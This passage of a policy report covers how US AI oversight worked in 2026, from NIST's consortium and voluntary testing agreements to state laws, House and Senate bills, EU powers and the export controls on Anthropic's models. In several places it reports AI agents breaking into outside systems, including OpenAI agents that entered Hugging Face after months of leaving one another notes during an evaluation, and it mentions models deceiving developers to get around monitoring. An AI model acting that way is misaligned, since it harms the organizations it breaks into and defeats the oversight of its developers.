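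A consortium's silence on a subject is the hardest failure to see, because it leaves no document to criticize. One check is to compare the subjects the consortium began with and those it works on now. NIST's consortium, for example, no longer lists fairness and red teaming among the expertise it wants. The members may not be to blame, since the change followed a new administration's priorities. A designer has to guard against silence that the government imposes as well as silence that suits the members.

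NIST's publicity rules make all these failures harder to notice. Members may describe the consortium in public only with a fixed paragraph from their contract, and must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. The fixed paragraph stops companies from using membership to advertise their products, which is a reasonable aim. But it also stops a professor who thinks a task group has stalled, or that one company has captured it, from freely saying so. A ban on implying NIST's endorsement would prevent the advertising and leave members free to criticize.

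The Young-Cantwell bill would help a little by requiring NIST to set up a consortium for CAISI within 180 days, consult it at least once a quarter, and report to Congress each year on what its members had contributed. The bill would not oblige any company to join or do any work. A sponsor who wanted better evidence could also require the consortium to publish minutes, attendance and successive drafts, except for trade secrets and dangerous biological details. Simcoe was able to measure the slowdown at the Internet Engineering Task Force because that body publishes its drafts and mailing lists.

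## What voluntary agreements can and cannot enforce

A member of NIST's consortium can skip every meeting without breaking the law, and an AI company can likewise ignore any of the other voluntary arrangements it has made with the US government since 2023. Enforcing a promise means imposing a legal consequence on whoever breaks it. Bad publicity or an angry call from the White House is only pressure, which can work very well but depends on someone being willing to apply it.

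### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Main promise | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's consortium | About 187 organizations | To contribute expertise, data or tools | NIST | NIST can drop the member |
| Testing agreements (2024, 2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | To let CAISI test models before and after release | CAISI | CAISI can complain or end the agreement |
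| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Developers that choose to | To give the government up to 30 days' early access | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | The order provides no penalty |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | To set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | Each company's auditors and board | The accord provides no penalty |

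Consortium members promise the least, and a company that has lost interest would hardly mind being dropped.

The testing agreements cover valuable unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also cover models before and after release, along with related research. A spokesperson described the renegotiated 2024 deals as memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Such memoranda normally record what the parties intend to do, and courts rarely order the parties to carry them out.

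The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests. Later in May 2026, the Commerce Department removed without explanation the part of its website that described the three new agreements, Transformer reported. An outsider who suspected a breach would first have to find out what the company had promised.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". A developer that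 offered only two days would still be within the terms.

The order explicitly does not authorize a mandatory licensing system, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. It also gives CAISI no role by name, though the lead agencies must consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director.

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was finished but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is only unpublished. It reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Open-weight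 models appear to be left out.

Twenty-eight organizations, ranging from Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump on September 9 to release the White House framework for testing AI models. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

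The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 has more political weight because the president and the companies' leaders signed it. Under its four layers of control, each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

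In November ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, but on December 3 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, agreed on dates with them. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no date for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

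The task force can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor. Judging whether the audit is any good will be much harder, because the company chooses the auditor and writes the standards for the controls. A company could write weak standards and still pass. None of the four layers requires a company to show a model to CAISI.

### When a company skips the test

Suppose a company with a testing agreement has also signed the accord, but releases a powerful closed model without first offering it to CAISI. The institute can ask for an explanation and for access now. It can also test the public version, with its safeguards in place, as any customer could. If it finds something alarming, it can warn the company and other agencies, but under the June halt it can't publish its assessment.

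CAISI can't ask a court to order a test, because the company never had a legal duty to allow one. Its remaining option is to end the agreement, but that would hurt CAISI more than the company, since CAISI would also lose early access to the next model.

Rival developers can do little more about a breach. Each testing agreement is between one company and the government, so competitors have no contract to enforce. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly on safety standards, and they could raise the breach at those meetings or in the Frontier Model Forum. If they jointly refused to do business with the offender, they might face an antitrust suit.

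They might also copy it. If a new model typically leads the market for three months, a 30-day review uses up a third of that time. A company that waits while its rivals don't loses sales to make everyone safer, much like the lone contributor in the free-rider example.

The public may not find out that a developer skipped government testing. The developer might mention such testing in its system cards, and journalists or customers could ask why one card omits it. But outsiders don't know the threshold for a covered model, so the developer could reply that the model fell below it.

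The rest of the government has much stronger tools than the institute. Executive Order 14409 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic. The department required Anthropic to get an export license before giving foreigners, including foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off worldwide. On June 26 the department allowed about 100 organizations to use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

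This was real enforcement, but not of a testing agreement. The reported trigger was a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic already had an agreement with CAISI, which seems to have tested the model days earlier, so cooperating with the testers did not protect the company.

Later in June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, with officials approving each customer. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called this "soft compliance". *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports her view that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. Five Democratic senators complained of changing, ad hoc instructions and asked for public rules.

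So a company that skips a test might face no consequences, or it might lose its product overnight. In October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). After the events of June, a company would take that warning seriously, but neither it nor CAISI could know in advance what would count as a failure.

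### How well companies have kept their promises

The best systematic evidence concerns eight earlier voluntary commitments, which the Biden White House negotiated and 16 companies accepted in 2023 and 2024. They cover matters such as security testing and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the commitments to score each company on its public disclosures.

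The average score was a little over 50 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that it never described would score zero. The low scores on weight security may partly reflect sensible secrecy. But the commitments were public promises, and 11 companies disclosed nothing the public could use to check whether they had kept the one on weight security.

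Companies did somewhat better on a simpler task. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish a policy on severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. During 2025, the evaluation nonprofit METR counted published policies from 12 of the 20 signatories. xAI produced a draft by the deadline but missed its own date for the final version by about three months.

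Three model releases in 2025 show how promised safety reporting can arrive late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its first safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. A late report doesn't prove that the tests were late, but customers choosing a model in the meantime had no results to read.

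Tests can also be too short. METR tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release in April 2025 and warned that the testing was done in a relatively short time and with simple tools. That month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient. Both accounts could be true, and without an agreed minimum testing time, nobody could say that OpenAI had broken a rule.

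The public record for 2026 is thinner. CAISI has not published an assessment since the June halt, and outsiders don't know which models the August framework covers, so they can't count how many tests companies skipped. The year's most serious incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, points to a different gap. According to Nolan's account of a talk by two OpenAI researchers, the agents had been leaving one another notes in an internal software repository since early May, while evaluating an unreleased model.

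A review just before launch would have come too late. Under the August framework, officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible, but a developer's staff may use a model for months before then. The accord does cover training, but it relies on internal teams to report dangers, and a new team will help only if executives listen to it. According to a New York Times report that Basu describes, OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

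### How a voluntary promise can acquire legal force

Contracts are the most reliable way to make voluntary guidance enforceable. NIST SP 800-171, which covers protecting sensitive government information, has no legal force by itself, but the Defense Department writes it into its contracts. A contractor that lies about complying can owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University paid $1.25 million to settle allegations that it lacked the security measures its defense and NASA contracts required.

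If agencies made a CAISI test a condition of buying AI, a vendor that falsely certified that its system had been tested could face the same penalty. The draft terms officials were circulating in spring 2026, however, were meant to stop vendors from restricting how agencies use the technology they buy, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House weighs reining in contractors’ control over how agencies use AI* (2026).

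The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against a company for deception if its public promises or other claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has used this power to police Safe Harbor and its successor, Privacy Shield, two voluntary privacy schemes that let American companies receive personal data from Europe. The FTC brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to belong.

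The FTC could easily bring a case against an AI company that falsely advertised a model as "government-tested." It would have a much harder case against a company that missed an accord deadline, because a promise to "aim" at something is difficult to prove false. For a first offense, the FTC usually gets an order rather than a fine, but violating that order can be expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. The FTC's priorities also follow the administration's. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in 2025, is now a vice chair of the AI task force.

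People harmed by a model can sue the developer for negligence, but they must show that it failed to take reasonable care. Courts often treat an industry's voluntary standards as evidence of what reasonable care is. If five developers test for a danger and a sixth does not, a court could count that against the sixth. Following common practice isn't a complete defense, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time.

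Negligence suits are slow and can be brought only after someone has been harmed. A plaintiff would have to show that the skipped test would probably have revealed the flaw and that fixing it would have prevented the injury, which is hard when the injury resulted from a criminal's misuse of the model. The threat of lawsuits can also weaken companies' promises, because a precise public commitment gives plaintiffs a standard to hold the company to, so its lawyers have good reason to prefer vague wording.

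Insurers could ask for safety tests before covering a developer, as many cyber insurers already ask for secure logins, and charge more or refuse cover if the developer skipped one. But they need data on losses to set a price, and little exists for AI so far. Some insurers have instead moved away from covering AI, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard clauses excluding harm from generative AI to their business liability policies. A very large developer can also go without insurance and pay for its own losses.

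State law is already turning some voluntary promises into duties. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, explain how they take account of national and international standards, and comply with the framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

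If a developer's framework states that CAISI will test every new model before release, skipping a test violates California law. The developer can avoid this by leaving that commitment out, or by changing its framework and publishing the reasons within 30 days. When it releases a model, it must also describe the role of outside evaluators, but it can lawfully report that they had none if that is true. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue, so publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

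SB 53 covers large developers' internal use of their own models, which the federal arrangements have mostly missed. Developers must regularly give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from this use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and California's emergency office may let them meet that duty by following equivalent federal rules or guidance. A well-written NIST document could therefore gain legal force in California without an act of Congress.

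New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. According to Mills, Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that requires outside audits, and its disclosure duties also start on January 1, 2027.

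These laws may not last. In December 2025 Trump created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the draft Great American AI Act would override many of them for three years. If California's law were overridden, a company that had written CAISI testing into its California framework could drop the testing without legal risk, unless the federal law contained a similar duty.

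### The case for keeping it voluntary

Developers have good reason to share less with an institute that can punish them. If an engineer's report of a strange result could lead to a fine or a ban, the company's lawyers will want to review every message first. Testers who can only advise may hear about a problem earlier, when the engineer only suspects it. Early reports matter a great deal in a new field, where developers often know more than the government about what to look for.

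The UK's AI Security Institute is the best evidence for this argument. It can't compel access either, yet developers list its findings in their system cards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed embarrassing incidents in 2026 in which their models broke into other organizations' systems. These disclosures are weaker evidence of what companies would volunteer, because SB 53 already required reports of some serious incidents, and Hugging Face or another victim might have gone public first.

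The June export controls weaken the argument. A company can't be confident that it is safe to share information with an advisory institute if another part of the same department can use that information to restrict its product. Nothing public shows that CAISI's tests of Anthropic's model led to the order, but a developer's lawyers would surely notice that the order followed the tests within days.

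Voluntary arrangements are also quick to make and change. The administration finished its testing framework within the 60 days Trump had set, and deadlines were added to the accord 65 days after the signing. Obernolte's bill had unanimous support in committee but was still waiting for a full House vote more than five months later. A column in Semafor compares AI testing with aviation in the 1920s, when nobody knew how to make flying safe and decades of regulation and research lay ahead. On that view, a law that locked in today's tests would do little good.

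But speed is useful only if the changes are good. The same flexibility let officials leave open-weight models out of the August framework, although the Chinese ones are among those that worry Washington most. It also let them keep the terms secret, whereas a company can read a statute and challenge it in court. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favors light regulation, told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" that could prove more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

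The Congressional Research Service also notes that the system has gaps if major developers decline to take part. So far most of the biggest American companies have joined, perhaps because they value the testers' advice or fear what the White House might do if they refused. A developer in serious financial trouble, or one with a result it wanted to hide, would have the most reason to stay away.

A company's candor depends more on what the government may do with the information than on whether the company had to provide it. The law requires people to file tax returns, for example, but also forbids officials to disclose them. Congress could likewise require access to models while limiting who may see the results and whether prosecutors may use them. H.R. 9363, as introduced, would protect developers' confidential data but would not require developers to provide any.

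## Powers that only a statute can give

Under a voluntary agreement, CAISI can get no more than a developer is willing to provide. Only a law can give it the power to demand a model or related records, require accident reports, license companies, stop a release or impose fines.

The statute has to state each power explicitly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could claim a power of vast economic importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. If an act only directed CAISI to "evaluate frontier models", the center could not safely claim a right to demand unreleased models. So for each power, a drafter should state which companies it covers, what triggers it, what procedure the government must follow, what the penalty is and where the company can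 appeal.

### H.R. 9363 grants none of these powers

Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the director to evaluate frontier systems developed in the United States. But it gives the director only a process for making "voluntary agreements" with developers to get access. If a developer declined, the director would still have to evaluate its systems, using the public versions, as CAISI does today.

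Adopting the center's standards would also be voluntary. The center would publish them after consulting developers and could assess whether companies were adopting them.

The bill denies the director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". It also states that it gives no new enforcement authority to the Commerce Secretary and no regulatory authority to any federal, state, local or tribal agency. These clauses largely answer Cruz's fear that an institute established by statute would drift into regulation. But they do not affect existing powers, including the Commerce Department's control of exports.

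The bill would give the director some influence inside the government. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

### The bar on using what companies share

H.R. 9363 would also protect information that a company gives the center for its work. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use it "to regulate an activity" of that company related to the information, and the center could not publish it without the company's consent.

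The argument for this bar is that companies are more candid when their reports can't become evidence against them. Similarly, when pilots report their mistakes to NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration may not use the reports to punish them, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes.

H.R. 9363 has no such exceptions. Suppose CAISI learned from a company's files that an unreleased model gave real help in making a pathogen. CAISI could urge the company to delay the release. But if the company released the model anyway, neither the Commerce Department nor California could rely on those files to restrict it. A developer that expected regulators to act might even send CAISI everything first, then argue that they could no longer use it. The bill preserves existing duties to report to other agencies, but it doesn't specify whether an agency could act on a report that CAISI also held.

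It is also unclear whether the bar covers CAISI's own test results. It applies to information that a developer "shared with or provided to" the director. A score that CAISI measured itself may not count, though a company could argue that the score came from a model it had provided.

Congress wrote a narrower bar on the use of shared information into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The bar protected companies' "lawful activities", but agencies could still use the information when developing rules against cyber threats. H.R. 9363 could adopt those limits and add an exception for imminent danger. It should also specify that governments may use anything they obtain independently.

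Some protection of this kind is worthwhile while testing is voluntary, but it makes much less sense once the law compels disclosure, because the government no longer has to persuade developers to cooperate. The June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), mixes the two approaches awkwardly. It repeats the bar but also requires CAISI to review compulsory audits and refer violations to the Attorney General. A developer could argue that the bar prevents the government from using the developer's submissions against it.

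### Who the law covers

Obernolte and Trahan followed that draft in July with a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and puts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Developer | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
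|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Report serious incidents; publish a report with each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual audit; register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a government-licensed auditor |

The June draft used revenue alone, with its main duties starting at $500 million a year. The sponsors argue, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, that counting AI spending as well spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. But a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter a higher tier, so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would escape the duties of a large developer unless an affiliate had enough revenue.

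The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

### Access to models and records

Neither House text gives CAISI a right to test an unreleased model. Both instead give a private auditor access to developers. The draft and the FRONTIER Act call this auditor an *independent verification organization*. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer must let its auditor see unredacted records, question staff and, where reasonably necessary, inspect its systems. The auditor reports at least every six months. The government can obtain the full report and its supporting materials, and can order an extra assessment, for instance after an accident.

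A sponsor who wants government staff to run the tests has to write a separate clause giving them that power. The clause should specify whether they may test a version of the model without safeguards, how long they may keep the model and where they may examine it. Testers who can only send questions to a model on the company's servers will learn less than those who can examine its weights, but the weights are less likely to be stolen.

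The company also needs a way to object before it faces a penalty. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that let police inspect hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to challenge an inspection before a neutral decision-maker. The government may also owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under a promise of secrecy, as the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

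### Reporting incidents

A reporting duty is only as clear as its definition of an incident. In its critique of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

The June draft would have covered any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, that includes every jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), so CAISI might have received thousands of trivial reports. The FRONTIER Act drops this category and covers the theft of model weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

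The deadline also changed, from 15 days to 72 hours. The 72 hours would start when the developer had enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. If an incident threatened death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

"Loss of control" is still undefined. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face would probably count, but lawyers could argue at length over whether the notes the agents had been leaving one another for months beforehand would count too. Examples in the statute or an early regulation would help settle such cases, which matters because the notes were the earlier warning.

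### Licenses

Licensing lets the government refuse permission, while registration mainly helps it identify who is operating. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to file an annual disclosure statement and pay a fee before developing or operating a frontier model. This is registration, because the bill gives the Commerce Department no grounds for rejecting a complete statement.

Auditors, by contrast, would need a license. They would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and that their methods were adequate. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license them. The draft had given that job to CAISI's director.

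Under the draft, an auditor would lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The FRONTIER Act makes an exception if the auditor had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but the developer ignored the recommendation. Without this exception, good auditors might avoid the riskiest developers, which need them most.

The FRONTIER Act sets no deadline for licensing the first auditor, and very large developers do not have to hire one until a licensed auditor has had capacity for a year. A department that disliked the law could keep the duty from ever taking effect by licensing nobody. The draft instead required companies to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment, whether or not one existed. A drafter could set a deadline for the first license and provide for temporary government audits if the department missed it.

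### Stopping a release

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incidents covered include help with a chemical or biological weapon and cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. An auditor who found such a danger would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

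The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close. If the Secretary served an order on March 1, the rest of the timetable would run as follows:

- The company could apply for a hearing until March 11.
- If it applied that day, the Secretary would have to decide by April 10.
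- The provisional order would lapse by April 15 at the latest.
- A final order issued on April 15 would last until July 14, and the Secretary could renew it for another 90 days on a fresh finding.

The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC. It could challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final one was issued. This 45-day gap in court review is probably the law's weakest point. Some courts have treated software code as speech, and in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a prompt judicial decision when government holds back speech. A right to go before a judge within a week or two would make the power easier to defend.

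A separate bipartisan bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

### Fines

Both House texts allow fines of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. Defying an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who defied one willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day.

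At $1 million a day, the fine for a year-long violation would be $365 million. That is more than a fifth of average annual revenue for a company that has just entered the top tier, but only 0.7 percent for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. A fine set as a share of revenue would burden the two companies more evenly.

The Attorney General would have to sue to collect a fine, and some state attorneys general could also sue. Requiring a lawsuit is a sensible precaution after *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for securities fraud in its own tribunal because the defendant had a right to a jury.

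Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer could be fined for shutting its auditor out or for not answering the auditor's recommendations, but the Act's list of finable offenses doesn't include leaving a serious weakness in place after answering. Unless regulations filled the gap, the government's main remedy would be an emergency order, which it could use only when catastrophe was imminent.

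### Testing before release

Other proposals would make developers wait for a test or an audit before releasing a model. The best known is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have to take part before putting a model on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Because the bill makes release conditional only on taking part, a developer could apparently still release a model that did badly.

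Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. Setting a minimum with no maximum is risky, because a court could find the total penalty excessive for a minor breach.

Cantwell's October framework would go further on model release. NIST experts would write enforceable standards, and developers should not release covered models until an independent audit confirms that the models meet those standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The framework also calls for specialized standards for open-source models. But Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes it as principles for Congress, so a sponsor would still have to turn it into a bill.

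Under Cantwell's approach, a shortage of auditors would delay releases. The FRONTIER Act would allow models to be released unless the government acted, so a shortage of government staff would let more of them through unexamined. A legislator who prefers Cantwell's approach should budget for enough auditors, or the queue will add an unplanned restriction on developers.

In a third approach, Senate leaders Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a bill in September that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the bill would also let the government block an unsafe model, and a company could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might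 be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. The negotiators had not agreed on who should run the tests. Another mandatory proposal, the American AI Security Act, followed on September 18, according to Mills.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | House science committee approved it in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced July 2026; still in committee in early September |
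| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | No published text in mid-September 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced September 2026 |
| Cantwell framework | Principles, October 2026 |

Compulsory powers have supporters in both parties. The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). But the old dispute over state laws divides these supporters. A coalition letter to Senate leaders from ARI (2026) asks for binding standards and mandatory audits while leaving states free to add more. The libertarian Cato Institute would accept a federal framework only if it overrode state rules (Londono,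 *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, 2026).

### The EU AI Office

The European Union already has most of these powers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, so the office, like CAISI, began without a founding statute. Legislators created the powers later that year in the EU's AI Act, which assigns them to the Commission and has the office carry out the enforcement.

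The EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills. Providers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, secure them and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet the threshold. They don't need the Commission's approval to release a model.

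The Commission can demand documents. If those don't show whether a company is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the source code. It can also require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined for refusing access or giving false information as well as for breaking the main duties. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion. At the FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day, a single violation would have to last more than four years to reach that amount. The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

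The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. It is too early to judge the powers by their use, because the Commission must send a company preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it.

The EU's experience shows how a voluntary code can work alongside a law. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies are still bound by the act and must show in some other way that they meet the duties covered by the parts they did not sign. An American company that leaves a CAISI agreement is not bound by any comparable law.

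### Export controls on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026, the US government used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress had passed for other purposes, to stop a release. The act lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sending sensitive technology abroad. Giving a foreigner access to such technology inside the United States can also count as an export.

The department usually announces controls in a published rule, but it can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells that company alone that it now needs a license. It sent Nvidia one in 2022 about the company's most advanced AI chips. According to Mills, the June letter that led Anthropic to turn off Mythos and Fable was the first direct use of export controls on AI model weights.

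The letter gave the government a great deal of power with few procedural requirements. The department did not have to publish its reasons or hold a hearing before sending it, and the 2018 act exempts such decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A willful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

The power is also poorly suited to AI safety. It controls who may receive a technology. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, but a company that could might have kept serving Americans with the same weak safeguards. The department also cannot use the power to order a test or a repair. CAISI had no formal role in the decision.

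H.R. 9363 would not have prevented the order, because it leaves existing powers in place. Its bar on using company information would have mattered only if the department had relied on something Anthropic gave CAISI. But the bill would have required the White House to include CAISI's director in any interagency process on the matter.

The FRONTIER Act would change more, because its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to block an order that bypassed this procedure. But officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as espionage. The new procedure also might not have gotten Anthropic's case heard any sooner, because a provisional order could run for 45 days before an ordinary challenge reached a judge, and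 the June controls lasted 18 days.

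## Keeping the institute independent of the White House and of industry

A law can give an institute power over companies and still leave the White House free to dismiss its director and hold back its findings. CAISI is open to this control because the executive branch created it and can reorganize it at will. It also relies on AI companies for models, staff and tools, which puts it at risk of *capture*, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check. H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill to write the center into law, would do little to reduce either risk.

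### From the 2025 layoffs to the November report

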